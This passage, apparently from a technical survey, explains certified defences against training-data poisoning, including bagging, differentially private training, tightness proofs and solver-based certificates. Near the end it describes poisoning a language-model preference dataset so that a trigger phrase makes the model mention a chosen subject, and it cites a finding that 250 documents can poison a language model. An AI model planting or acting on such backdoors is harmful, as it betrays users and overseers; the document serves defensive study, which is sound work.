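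Sampling also explains most of the gain over RAB in the backdoor experiment described earlier. Rose and Oprea still certified just over 45% of test images at 2% poisoning, while RAB certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. RAB's noise has to mask all 260 poisoned images, a combined movement of about 16, whereas a sample of 100 contains only two of them on average, a combined movement of about 1.4.

Rose and Oprea say that they don't yet understand how best to divide the work between sampling and noise.

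### Differentially private training

The defender can also put the randomness inside the training algorithm. Differential privacy was designed to protect people whose records are in a dataset, by ensuring that no single record has much effect on what an algorithm releases. An algorithm has this property if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set A of possible outputs,

Pr(output from D in A) ≤ β × Pr(output from D′ in A) + η,

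where β is close to 1 and η is close to 0. (The usual notation is e^ε for β and δ for η.) If the output is a trained model, a poisoned example can have no more influence than any other record. Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this in 2019, in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, to guarantee a classifier's expected accuracy under poisoning.

For a single prediction and η = 0, the argument is the same as for label flips. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most β. With β = 1.35 and a vote of 99%, the other labels start with 1%, and 13 changes can raise that to at most about 49%. Random label flipping is an old privacy technique called randomised response, in which people answer a sensitive question falsely with a known probability.

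The standard way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. At each step, it selects every training example independently with a small probability γ and computes a gradient, or parameter change, for each selected example. It then shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum before updating the model. One example can therefore shift the sum by at most the fixed length, and the noise hides much of that shift. These small influences accumulate over thousands of training steps, and it is difficult to add them up without overstating the total.

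*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, published in May 2026, does this with privacy profiles. A single pair of β and η describes an algorithm only roughly, so the profile records the smallest valid η for every β. This is the same information as Rose and Oprea's hockey-stick divergences. For a given attack, the prediction is safe if

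max over β of (p₁ − η(β))/β + max over β of (1 − p₂ − η(β))/β > 1.

The first term is the lowest probability the winner can have after the attack. The second is the lowest probability that a model votes for something other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead. Bagging fits this formula too. At β = 1, its η is the probability q, and the condition becomes p₁ − p₂ > 2q.

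The paper derives the profile for DP-SGD from the number of the attacker's examples that take part in each step. In its CIFAR-10 experiments γ was 0.00256, for an average of 128 examples per step. If the attacker has inserted 100 examples, a step includes none of them about 77% of the time and exactly one about 20% of the time. The paper calculates the effect of each possible number, weights it by that number's probability, and combines the steps numerically with software written for privacy research. It repeats this for every mixture of insertions and deletions.

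The main comparison is with *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023), which certified individual predictions of models trained with DP-SGD, using a less precise measure of privacy. The 2026 paper reports that the earlier proof wrongly assumes r altered examples together shift the sum of gradients by at most one fixed length, when each of them can shift it that far. If this criticism is right, the 2023 method can overstate the radius.

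The paper therefore supplies a corrected version for the comparison. The correction is safe but very pessimistic, because it treats a step that includes any of 100 altered examples as if all 100 could pull in the same direction. The paper avoids this by counting how many altered examples each step includes, and it reports higher certified accuracy than the earlier analysis on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

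The paper observes that at these settings each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise of strength σ/γ, where σ is 3 in units of the fixed gradient length. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take about 3,125 steps. As a rough estimate under this approximation, a vote of 99% to 1% would withstand nearly 50 insertions or deletions, close to the limit of 50 for a unanimous partition ensemble with 100 parts. The radius is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training steps, so the defender has to trade a larger radius against a better-trained model.

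Private training lets every model learn from the whole dataset, which should help on tasks where a few hundred examples are not enough. But the noise reduces accuracy, and the experiments started from a network already trained on ImageNet, whose data the guarantee does not cover. As in bagging, estimating the vote probabilities requires training many models, but here each one needs a full training run instead of a short one on a small sample.

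## What it means for a radius to be tight

A certified radius can be "tight" in three senses. It is tight for the votes if no larger one can be proved from the vote probabilities alone. It is tight for the classifier if it equals the exact radius, so that some slightly larger attack would change the prediction. It is tight for the task if no other classifier could withstand a larger attack and still learn to predict x correctly. The tightness theorems for bagging prove only that the radius is tight for the votes.

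### Tight for the votes

Suppose bagging certifies a radius r* from a lower bound p₁ on the winner's vote probability and an upper bound p₂ on the runner-up's. Jia and colleagues prove that for every budget above r*, there is some base learner whose votes fit these bounds, and some poisoned dataset within the budget, for which the winner loses or only ties. The theorem has three conditions. With c classes, and samples of k examples from a training set of n, they are

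p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1,  p₁ + (c − 1)p₂ ≥ 1,  and p₁ and p₂ are whole multiples of 1/n^k.

The two inequalities exclude bounds that are needlessly loose. For example, if there are three classes, with p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1, the two losing classes together have at most 0.2, so the winner must have at least 0.8. The true vote gap is then at least 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the defender can certify a larger radius. Exact probabilities always satisfy both inequalities, but estimates may not. Jia and colleagues' algorithm enforces p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 by capping the runner-up's bound at 1 − p₁. The last condition is a technicality that arises because each possible sample has probability 1/n^k, so the probability of any set of samples is a multiple of 1/n^k.

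The proof constructs the harmful base learner. For a two-class dataset the size of MNIST (60,000 images), with samples of 100 images and a vote of 75% to 25%, bagging certifies 172 modifications. If an attacker chooses any 173 training images to replace, a random sample of the original training set contains at least one of them with probability 25.08%.

Let the base learner return the winning label for every sample that contains one of those originals, and for enough other samples to bring the total to 75%. It returns the other label for the remaining 25% and for any sample that contains a replacement. The data contain no replacements before the attack, so the vote is 75% to 25%, as required. After the attack, samples with replacements make up the 25.08% that previously contained at least one of the 173 originals, and the base learner returns the other label for all of them. The original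 winner now loses by 49.92% to 50.08%.

Nobody would build this learner, because it has to single out 173 images and their replacements in advance, and a different budget would need a different learner. But it casts the same votes on the original data as an ordinary learner, so a defender who looks only at the votes can't rule it out.

Jia and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from statistics, to show that no learner with these votes could do worse. The lemma gives a way to find the set of samples that loses the most probability in an attack. One starts with the samples whose probability falls by the largest proportion and adds others in that order until the set reaches the required size. Samples containing a removed image come first, because the attack makes them impossible.

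Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information than the vote probabilities. The improvements on plain partitioning all use extra information about which models share data, how each model scores the losing classes, or how many label flips it takes to change a model's vote.

### Two rounding terms and a different sampling rule

Chen and colleagues report a tighter certified radius for bagging than Jia and colleagues. The two formulas differ by a pair of rounding terms. Jia and colleagues' proof uses a set of samples whose total probability matches the winner's vote share, so it has to round that share to a multiple of 1/n^k, and likewise for the runner-up. Chen and colleagues add up the worst-case losses directly and don't need to round. They note that the rounding terms are above zero in almost all cases.

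This is true, but it almost never changes the radius. Each rounding term is smaller than 1/n^k, which is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁸ for samples of 100 from 60,000 images. In the example above, one more modified image raises the required vote gap by about 0.0025. The rounding terms can affect a whole-number radius only if the vote gap is within about 10⁻⁴⁷⁷ of the threshold, and ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, can't resolve a difference that small.

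Other differences between the papers have a larger effect. When estimating the probabilities, Jia and colleagues divide the permitted error probability among all the classes, while the algorithm printed in Chen and colleagues' paper divides it between two bounds. For a unanimous vote among 1,000 models on MNIST, dividing it between two bounds raises the radius from 403 to 405.

They also treat ties differently. Chen and colleagues count a tie as safe, so their formula certifies 10 modifications for the dataset of 60 spam and 40 legitimate emails, with one email per sample. If ties go to "legitimate", the correct radius is 9.

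The improvement in Chen and colleagues' experiments on the handwritten 1s and 7s comes from the sampling rule. Certified accuracy reaches zero at a budget of 868 under binomial selection, which has a slight advantage when samples are this small, and at 857 under sampling with replacement, which is Jia and colleagues' method.

Chen and colleagues also argue that their bound is tight, because every inequality in their proof can hold with equality. This tightness again applies to the votes under a given sampling rule, so a defender may still get a larger radius by choosing another rule.

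### Tight for the classifier

The majority-label classifier shows how far a radius that is tight for the votes can fall below the exact radius. Suppose the defender applies bagging to it on the 60–40 dataset and the attacker can only modify emails. Each base model is trained on k emails drawn with replacement and returns their most common label. Ties can't occur if k is odd.

For every odd k, the exact radius of this ensemble is 9, the same as without bagging, because a majority of the k emails is more likely to be spam than not whenever spam makes up more than half of the dataset. Under the bagging formula, the certified radius is the largest number of modifications ρ for which the vote gap is more than 2(1 − (1 − ρ/100)^k).

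| Emails per sample | Probability of a "spam" vote | Certified radius | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 73.3% | 2 | 9 |
| 99 | about 98% | 0 | 9 |

With one email per sample, the certificate is exact, because a sample that contains a modified email contains nothing else. With three emails per sample, the vote gap is 29.6 percentage points. Certifying the prediction against five modifications requires a gap of 28.5 points, and certifying it against six requires 33.9, so the certified radius is 5.

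After six modifications, 16.9% of samples contain at least one modified email. The certificate counts all of those votes as lost, which would cut the "spam" vote from 64.8% to 47.9%. But the most damaging six modifications only reduce the share of spam in the dataset from 60% to 54%, which lowers the "spam" vote to 56.0%. The actual drop is smaller because many samples with one modified email still contain two untouched spam emails and so still produce a "spam" vote.

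This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem, whose conditions are all met here. Their construction yields another base learner that has the same 64.8% "spam" vote and always returns "spam" when its sample contains any of six particular emails. Replacing those six emails changes the ensemble's prediction, so its exact radius is 5. The two ensembles have the same vote probabilities, but their exact radii are 9 and 5. Someone who knows only the votes can't tell which ensemble is in use, so they can't certify a radius larger than 5.

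Larger samples make the vote more lopsided but shrink the certified radius. With 99 emails per sample, a single modified email appears in 63% of samples, and no vote gap is large enough to certify anything. To prove the full radius of 9, the defender has to use the fact that the base learner counts labels. The same kind of analysis is much harder for a neural network, though researchers have managed it for some small models.

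### Tight for the task

Even an exact radius describes only one classifier. To ask whether another could do better, we have to exclude those that ignore their data, such as the constant filter with its infinite radius. Wang and colleagues propose a limit for the rest, which they call the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Suppose even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict x correctly. Then with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. (In this part, n is the number of examples needed, not the size of the training set.)

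In the formal version, n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner predicts the most likely label for x with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that for every plausible learner and every N, an attacker who knows the data distribution can reduce the probability of a correct prediction to that of a random guess, using on average at most a constant multiple of N/n insertions and deletions. The informal reason is that if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, n examples drawn at random will contain about one poisoned example.

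Each input has its own limit. Wang and colleagues note that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9, so its prediction should also withstand more poisoning.

They prove the conjecture for two simplified tasks. In one, the learner has to memorise labels. If there are 1,000 possible inputs, each with one of ten labels unrelated to the other inputs' labels, and 60,000 training examples, each input appears about 60 times. If an input x isn't in the training data, the learner can only guess its label. The learner needs about 2,200 examples to have a 90% chance of predicting correctly, so N/n is 60,000/2,200, or about 27. An attacker can remove all information about x by deleting its 60 or so copies, and no defence can recover from that.

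In the other, there are as many inputs as classes, and each input belongs to a different class. This is like software that sorts images perfectly into groups but has no names for the groups. With c classes, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to c. The attacker swaps the names of two classes by relabelling about 2N/c examples. A learner that takes its class names from the data will then swap the two classes in its predictions.

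If the conjecture is right, partitioning is close to the best possible defence. With N/n parts, each model has enough data to be right most of the time, and the radius is a constant fraction of N/n. The memorisation task gives an idea of the fraction. A classifier that returns the most common label among the copies of x has an exact radius of 59 insertions or deletions, which is practically the limit. Partitioning the data into 60 parts gives about 38 models that have seen x, and if the others abstain, the certified radius is about 19. (The copies of x are identical, so an ordinary hash would send them all to one part. Gao and colleagues, who analyse a similar method, modify the hash to handle repeated examples.)

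The conjecture also implies that any defence clearly stronger than partitioning must contain a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues tested this on a nearest-neighbour defence, which classifies an image by the labels of similar training images. This defence had tolerated much more poison than partitioning on CIFAR-10 at low accuracy. They built a base learner that compares images the same way, by the directions of edges, and abstains if it finds no similar image. Partitioning with this base learner was about as robust as the original defence.

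We can't tell from this how close existing certificates for photographs are to the limit, because nobody knows the smallest n for a dataset like CIFAR-10. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model at every dataset size, but that doesn't answer the question either. The conjecture limits what the best defence could withstand, so a model that withstands less is consistent with it.

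### Noisy labels

Nobody appears to have published a general proof or refutation of the conjecture. Wang and colleagues support it with a more general argument about two possible data distributions, U and V, that call for different predictions at x and are separated by a total variation distance δ. An attacker can make data from U look exactly like data from V by changing δN examples on average, so no defence can tolerate that many changes. A learner also needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell U from V. If it needs only about that many, then n is about 1/δ and the attacker needs about N/n changes, as the conjecture says.

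But a learner may need far more data than this minimum. Suppose 51% of emails are spam, and the task is to learn which label is more common. The alternative distribution has 49% spam, so δ is 0.02. For a learner that is right 90% of the time in both cases, the argument gives a minimum of 40 emails. A learner that picks the most common label in its sample needs about 4,100 emails to be right that often, because random variation hides such a small difference in smaller samples.

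With a million training emails, N/n is therefore about 240. But in the majority-label classifier, the more common label leads by about 20,000 emails, so an attacker has to insert about that many to produce a tie. The mismatch grows without limit as the share of spam approaches 50% and the dataset grows. So with noisy labels, the conjecture can't hold with one constant for all tasks, and if the constant may differ from task to task, the conjecture predicts little.

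Partitioning does better here than the conjecture predicts. If each part contained one email, the vote gap would be only 2%, but with a million votes the certified radius would still be about 10,000. Making the parts large enough for each model to be accurate would be a mistake, because there would be only 240 parts and the radius could not exceed 120.

The same gap affects a third task that Wang and colleagues analyse, in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points and the learner has to find the class whose centre is nearest to x. They prove that the learner needs at least a certain number of clean examples, and that a matching fraction of poison is enough to break any defence. To confirm the conjecture, they would also have to prove that this number of clean examples is sufficient. It isn't sufficient when the centres are almost equally distant from x, for the same reason as with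 the emails.

### Limits on the error rate

Learning theorists have proved related limits on the overall error rate when the attacker sees each test input before choosing the poison. These results concern a whole class of rules, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane in two, and must hold for any distribution of data.

Gao and colleagues first show that, when some rule in the class labels everything correctly, the error can still be made as small as desired if the attacker's budget b grows more slowly than the number of training examples N. One of their learners trains on a random subsample of √(N/b) examples. With a million examples and a budget of 100, the subsample contains 100 examples and has at most a 1% chance of including poison. As N grows, the subsample gets larger and the chance of poison gets smaller. This works only if the attacker can't predict the subsample. Their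 stronger result, which comes with certificates, uses partitioning and a majority vote.

They also show that a budget equal to a fixed share of the data can make robust learning of linear classifiers impossible. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) show that when an attacker can poison a share η of the data, the lowest error rate that any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3. They also give a learner that achieves the lowest possible error rate and certifies a radius of roughly ηN for all but a share of test inputs close to that rate.

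This supports the N/n rule in the worst case. To keep the error below ε, a learner can tolerate about εN/d poisoned examples, which is N divided by the roughly d/ε examples it would need without poison. But the lower limit comes from a distribution chosen to be difficult, so a particular task may allow many more poisoned examples.

The best guarantee is weaker when labels are noisy. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that the attacker can push the learner's error rate about √(dη) above that of the best rule, ignoring logarithmic factors. If dη is 0.01, this is about 0.1, ten times as much as without noise. More data doesn't remove the problem, because for every learner there is a distribution on which the attacker can do this much damage at infinitely many training set sizes.

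Their result also requires the learner to make random predictions. A learner that predicts a coin toss by always choosing the more common side in 10,000 earlier tosses has a tipping point at 5,000 heads. If the coin is fair, the number of heads will almost always be within 150 of that point, so an attacker who knows how the coin landed can nearly always force a wrong prediction by altering about 150 of the earlier tosses. Hanneke and colleagues showed that every deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind. The weakness doesn't arise in the example of emails with 51% spam because, with that many emails, 51% is far enough from the tipping point.

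A randomised learner can replace the tipping point with a gradual change. It might predict heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of heads in the data goes from 40% to 60%. An attacker who alters 1% of the tosses can then shift this probability by only 5 percentage points. But with 55% heads, the learner predicts tails a quarter of the time even without an attack. Chornomaz and colleagues use a more general version, borrowed from differential privacy, that is exponentially more likely to choose rules with fewer training errors. They also show how to adapt such a learner so that its guarantee holds even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance. The guarantee limits the average error over many inputs, so an individual prediction near the old tipping point can still have a radius of zero.

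## Radii computed from the training procedure itself

For the majority-label classifier, a proof based only on votes often certified a radius far below the true 9, because it ignored how the learner works. Other methods take the learning procedure into account. Some track how poisoning can change a model's parameters during training, and others exploit learners that depend on their data in a simple way. Most can certify a single ordinary model without training an ensemble, but exact answers have so far required very small problems or strong simplifications.

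### Tracking every value a parameter could take

At each step of training, a neural network's learning algorithm computes a gradient for every example in a batch. The gradient measures how the error on that example changes with each parameter. The algorithm then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and colleagues presented in full in 2025, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. After each step, these limits enclose every value the parameter could have under any permitted poisoning. After training, the defender calculates the range of scores each label could receive at x. If the predicted label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no permitted poisoning can change the prediction.

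Gradient descent can learn the majority-label classifier. Suppose the model has one parameter, w, which starts at 0, and returns "spam" if w is above 0 after training. Let y be 1 for a spam label and −1 for a legitimate one, and let the error be (w − y)²/2, whose gradient is w − y. With 60 spam and 40 legitimate emails in the batch, the average gradient at w = 0 is −0.2. If each step subtracts a tenth of the average gradient from w, the first step moves w to 0.02.

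If the attacker can flip up to five labels, the average gradient ranges from −0.3, when five legitimate labels are changed to spam, to −0.1, when five spam labels are changed to legitimate. The smallest and largest possible values of w after one step are therefore exactly 0.01 and 0.03.

At the second step the gradient depends on w, which is now uncertain. To find the new lower limit, the method starts from the lowest possible w, 0.01, and subtracts a tenth of the highest possible average gradient. That gradient is 0.03 − 0.1 = −0.07, so the limit is 0.017. But this calculation uses both w = 0.01 and w = 0.03, and w cannot have both values at once. The true minimum is 0.019. The error is small, but it carries over into the next step and grows.

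| Training steps | True range of w with up to five flips | Calculated limits | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 to 0.030 | 0.010 to 0.030 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.019 to 0.057 | 0.017 to 0.059 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.041 to 0.123 | 0.021 to 0.143 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.057 to 0.171 | −0.0005 to 0.228 | 4 |
| 15 | 0.079 to 0.238 | −0.159 to 0.477 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.093 to 0.278 | −0.798 to 1.169 | 0 |

The exact radius is 9 in every row. After T steps, the certified radius is the largest whole number below

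10 × (1 − 0.9^T) / (1.1^T − 1).

Each step of real training shrinks any earlier deviation in w by a tenth, but the calculation treats each step as enlarging it by a tenth, so after 25 steps the calculation no longer guarantees anything.

### Larger models and other kinds of poisoning

Larger models have looser limits for two more reasons. For each parameter, the method assumes the attacker poisons whichever examples affect that parameter most, although a real attacker has to choose one set of examples for all the parameters. The method also lets the attacker use the whole budget again in every batch.

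How the method bounds the average gradient depends on the poisoning model. Suppose a batch has four examples, with gradients of 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 for some parameter. If the attacker can remove one example, the average can range from about −0.27, if the 0.8 is removed, to 0.2, if the −0.6 is removed. If the attacker can replace an example with anything, the new gradient could be arbitrarily large, so the defender has to clip every gradient during training, for example to between −1 and 1. The average then lies between −0.45 and 0.4.

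In a batch of 4,000 examples with the same mix of gradients, one replacement could move the average by at most 0.00045, which is why larger batches give tighter limits. Sosnin and colleagues found that they often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get a meaningful guarantee, and that wider or deeper networks and higher learning rates weakened the guarantee.

The method typically adds less time than a second training run would take. For label flips on MNIST, it computed its guarantees in a few seconds, while Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours. But the ensemble's guarantees were stronger in every test. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say the limits become too loose to be useful after only a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

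The method works better when only a small part of a network is trained. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues started with a network that could tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones but had not been trained on scans showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. They then trained only its last layer, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy as long as no more than about 600 of the 3,000 drusen labels in a batch could be false. The guarantee does not cover the data used to train the original network.

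### Optimising over several steps at once

MIBP-Cert, a method by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, replaces the interval arithmetic with an optimisation problem for each training step. A solver looks for the smallest and largest value each parameter could have after the step, with the constraint that a parameter has the same value everywhere it appears in that step. Between steps, however, the method keeps only these limits and discards information about which parameter values can occur together.

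Sosnin and colleagues measured how much this matters for a ten-parameter model trained on 128 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The attacker could flip one label. The table shows the combined width of the ten parameter ranges after 14 batches.

| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact optimisation, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
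| Linear approximation of all 14 steps together | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact optimisation of all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Optimising each step exactly removed less than half of the width. Optimising all of training as one problem removed nearly all of the rest. Because there were only 128 possible flips, the researchers could also retrain the model on every poisoned dataset, and for each exact limit they found a flip that reached it.

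### Attack, training and prediction in one program

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues added the attack and the test predictions to the same optimisation problem. The result is a mixed-integer program, which maximises a quantity subject to constraints that link the unknowns, some of which must be whole numbers.

In the optimisation program, each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise. These variables can sum to at most ρ, so the attacker can alter at most ρ examples. Other variables represent the altered features and labels, the model's parameters after every training step, and the final prediction for each test input. The constraints reproduce the training algorithm's arithmetic, so the poisoned data determines the parameters and predictions. The program maximises the number of test errors.

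The solver approaches the worst case from above and below. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is a working attack, because it specifies which examples to alter and how, and training on the altered data would cause the predicted errors. The worst case must therefore be at least as bad as this attack.

To find an upper limit on the damage, the solver relaxes the problem, for instance by allowing an example to be 40% poisoned. The relaxed problem is easier to solve, and its worst case is at least as damaging as the real one. The resulting limit, called a dual bound, is a certificate. To tighten it, the solver splits the problem into cases, such as one where the attacker alters example 17 and one where example 17 stays clean. It drops any case that cannot contain a more damaging attack than the best one found so far.

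Suppose the solver has a dual bound of 9.4 and has found an attack that causes six errors. The worst attack then causes between six and nine errors. When the lower and upper bounds are equal, the defender knows the exact worst case at that budget.

### One budget after another

Sosnin and colleagues report the worst-case accuracy over a test set, not the radius of a single prediction. The same program can compute the radius if x is the only test input and any change from its current label counts as an error. The maximum number of errors is then either 0 or 1. The defender solves the program for a budget of 1, then 2, and so on until the maximum is 1. The exact radius is one less than that budget. For the majority-label classifier under label flips, the first nine programs would return 0 and the tenth would return 1, so the radius is 9.

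Any dual bound below 1 proves a budget safe, because the bounded quantity is 1 if some attack within the budget changes the prediction and 0 otherwise.

A solver that runs out of time can still bound the exact radius. If it proves that budgets up to 4 are safe, reaches no conclusion for 5 and 6, and finds an attack with a budget of 7, the certified radius is 4 and the exact radius is 4, 5 or 6.

All the models in the experiments had a single linear layer. The label-flipping test, called Halfmoons, again used two crescents, with 100 training points, 40 test points and nine features computed from each point's position. The solver had an hour for each budget and found the exact worst case only for budgets of five flips or fewer. For larger budgets, its certificates were valid but not exact.

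Trying every possible attack is also feasible at the smallest budgets. There are about 4 million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels, and the software can retrain the model on each one. There are about 1.2 billion ways to flip exactly six, so for label flips the method's exact results extend only slightly beyond what brute force can do. Larger budgets are possible on other problems. For a linear regression on 320 diabetes patients, the researchers report the optimal way to disrupt training by altering 50 of the target values by a limited amount.

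Earlier methods that track the training process, including Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-Cert, gave a certified accuracy of 0% on all of these problems. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned example makes up a large share of a batch. The exact method currently gives useful bounds for a linear model trained on about a hundred points, while interval arithmetic can handle image networks but gives much looser bounds.

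Both methods rely on the fixed starting parameters and data order described earlier. When Abstract Gradient Training allows for removals, it assumes that the affected batches shrink and the remaining examples stay in their original batches. A company that deletes five customers' records and retrains on freshly shuffled data might therefore see a prediction change even if its certificate covers five removals.

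### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no training steps to follow. It returns the most common label among the k training examples most similar to x. Inserting, deleting or modifying one example changes at most one member of this group, so the defender can compute a radius from the vote, as with a partition ensemble. If 50 neighbours vote 30 to 14 to 6 and the winner also wins ties, the radius is 8, even if every change is a modification. A hashed partition with the same vote would tolerate only four modifications, because each one can change two votes. Jia, Cao and Gong, who had certified bagging, published a certificate for nearest neighbours with Yupei Liu in 2022.

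The defender can do better by also considering the order of the neighbours by distance. Suppose k is 5 and the neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are spam, spam, spam, legitimate and legitimate. The vote is 3 to 2, so judging by the count alone, a single change might reverse it. However, each inserted email can push out only the farthest neighbour. The best attack inserts legitimate emails identical to x. The first two replace the two legitimate neighbours, which leaves the vote unchanged, and the third replaces a spam email and changes the prediction. The exact radius against insertions is therefore 2. Against label flips it is 0, because relabelling one spam neighbour reverses the vote.

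This reasoning requires a fixed measure of similarity. If a neural network trained on the same data computes the features, one poisoned example could change the distance between x and every other example.

A decision tree classifies an input using a series of questions about it, and the learning algorithm chooses the questions that best separate the classes. Deleting training examples can change both the questions chosen and the class counts that determine the final label. The 2019 method that certified a handwritten 7 against 192 poisoned examples keeps every question that could be the best choice after some permitted deletion, then checks the label each one leads to.

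Suppose a decision tree asks only one question, and the attacker may have contributed ten of the training emails. The email x contains both the word "invoice" and a link. Among the training emails with "invoice", 30 are legitimate and 4 are spam. Among those with a link, 25 are legitimate and 12 are spam. Suppose also that, whichever ten emails are deleted, the best question is still whether an email contains "invoice" or whether it contains a link. Deleting ten emails leaves at least 20 legitimate emails and at most 4 spam in the first group, and at least 15 legitimate and at most 12 spam in the second. The tree therefore classifies x as legitimate whichever ten emails are deleted.

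### Networks of infinite width

A neural network also becomes easier to analyse as its layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, and with suitable training, it behaves like a classifier that compares x with every training example and adds up their labels, giving more weight to similar examples. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of

Σ α_i y_i Q_i.

Here y_i is the label of training example i, and Q_i is the example's similarity to x, which depends on the network's design but not on the labels. Training determines the weights α_i. Flipping the label of example i changes y_i and can also change all the weights.

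*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses this formula to give the first exact certificate for neural networks against label flips. Unlike the methods that follow training, the certificate does not depend on a particular set of starting parameters. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, however, solving the resulting mixed-integer program is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

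Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this program by putting a low cap on the weights. If the cap is low enough, every weight reaches it whatever the labels are, so all the weights are equal. The prediction is then a vote in which each example counts in proportion to its similarity to x. To find the exact radius, the defender sorts the examples by how much they support the prediction and flips their labels, strongest first, until the prediction changes.

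Suppose six examples contribute 5, 4, 4, 3, −2 and −2, for a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the 5 lowers the total to 2, and flipping a 4 as well lowers it to −6, so the radius is 1. If every example were equally similar to x, the classifier would predict the majority label.

Sorting is quick enough for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A single model trained on all of them still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 label flips, whereas Levine and Feizi's ensembles had none beyond 500. But the low cap makes the model more robust partly by limiting how closely it can fit its data, which can reduce accuracy. The certified network was also very simple. It was infinitely wide, with one hidden layer and no non-linear operation, so it could only compute a linear function of image features extracted by a conventional network trained without labels.

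For a network of finite width w, the certificate is an approximation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a result that the network's output very probably differs from the infinite-width formula by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w. Increasing the width from 1,000 to a million reduces this bound only about sixteenfold. Without knowing the constant, a defender can't tell whether the difference could change a given prediction.

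### Graph networks

A graph network classifies linked items, so an attacker can add or delete links as well as flip labels.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* compares its own partition ensembles with the exact infinite-width method on a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation network. With 5% of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 66.5% for the ensemble and 68.7% for the exact method. With 10% flipped, it was 36.2% for the ensemble and 32.6% for the exact method. The ensemble can score higher even though its certificate can only underestimate its robustness, because the two methods certify different classifiers.

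Attacks on links cannot change the predictions of a classifier that ignores links, so its radius against them is infinite. On Cora-ML, such a classifier is 74.0% accurate, while a standard graph network without any defence reaches 78.8%. A link certificate is therefore useful on this dataset only if its certified accuracy stays above 74.0%. PGNNCert, an earlier partition method, fell below the link-ignoring baseline on every dataset tested. The 2026 ensembles exceed that baseline for some attack budgets by dividing the links into 800 parts and adding predicted links to each.

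This works only if linked items usually belong to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, the added labels and links began to help when about 60% of links joined items of the same class, and worked well when more than 70% did. If the attacker can change both labels and links, the smaller citation networks can be divided into only about ten parts, which is too few to certify much against even one change.

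The exact radii of these ensembles are unknown. In the paper's experiment, a link attack designed for a single graph network barely reduced the accuracy of an ensemble with 800 parts. An attack designed for the ensemble might reduce accuracy much more, but the paper describes developing one as an open problem.

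## What a radius tells a defender

A certified radius guarantees that every attack within it will fail, but only for one input and one poisoning model. Larger attacks may also fail, even though Chen and colleagues described the radius in 2020 as "the maximum attack intensity that the defense can defend".

Within those limits the guarantee is strong. An attacker who knows the data, the algorithm and the seeds, as Ghitu and Wicker assume, could rehearse the attack any number of times on a copy of the system and would still fail to change the prediction, right or wrong. (With bagging, the random draws must stay secret.)

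### Attacks larger than the radius

A larger attack may well fail, because real models are usually harder to corrupt than vote-based certificates assume.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this with an attack far larger than any certificate could cover. They poisoned about 10% of a dataset used to teach language models which answers people prefer, to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with a certain phrase. They compared a single model with an ensemble of 20, each trained on its own part of the data. With 20 models voting, a certificate can cover at most ten changes, and this attack was large enough to poison every part. In the worst case for the single model, the phrase made it mention the subject 49 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The ensemble's increase was 6 points in the same test, and it did better than the single model in all 24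 comparisons.

The experiment probably overstates the ensemble's robustness. Each of its models trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so they also had less time to learn the poison. The attack was not designed for an ensemble either. Still, the experiment shows that a defence can work against attacks much larger than anyone can certify. A certified radius of 0 is therefore weak evidence of danger, because the prediction may be fragile or the proof may just be too conservative.

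### When the data in hand may already be poisoned

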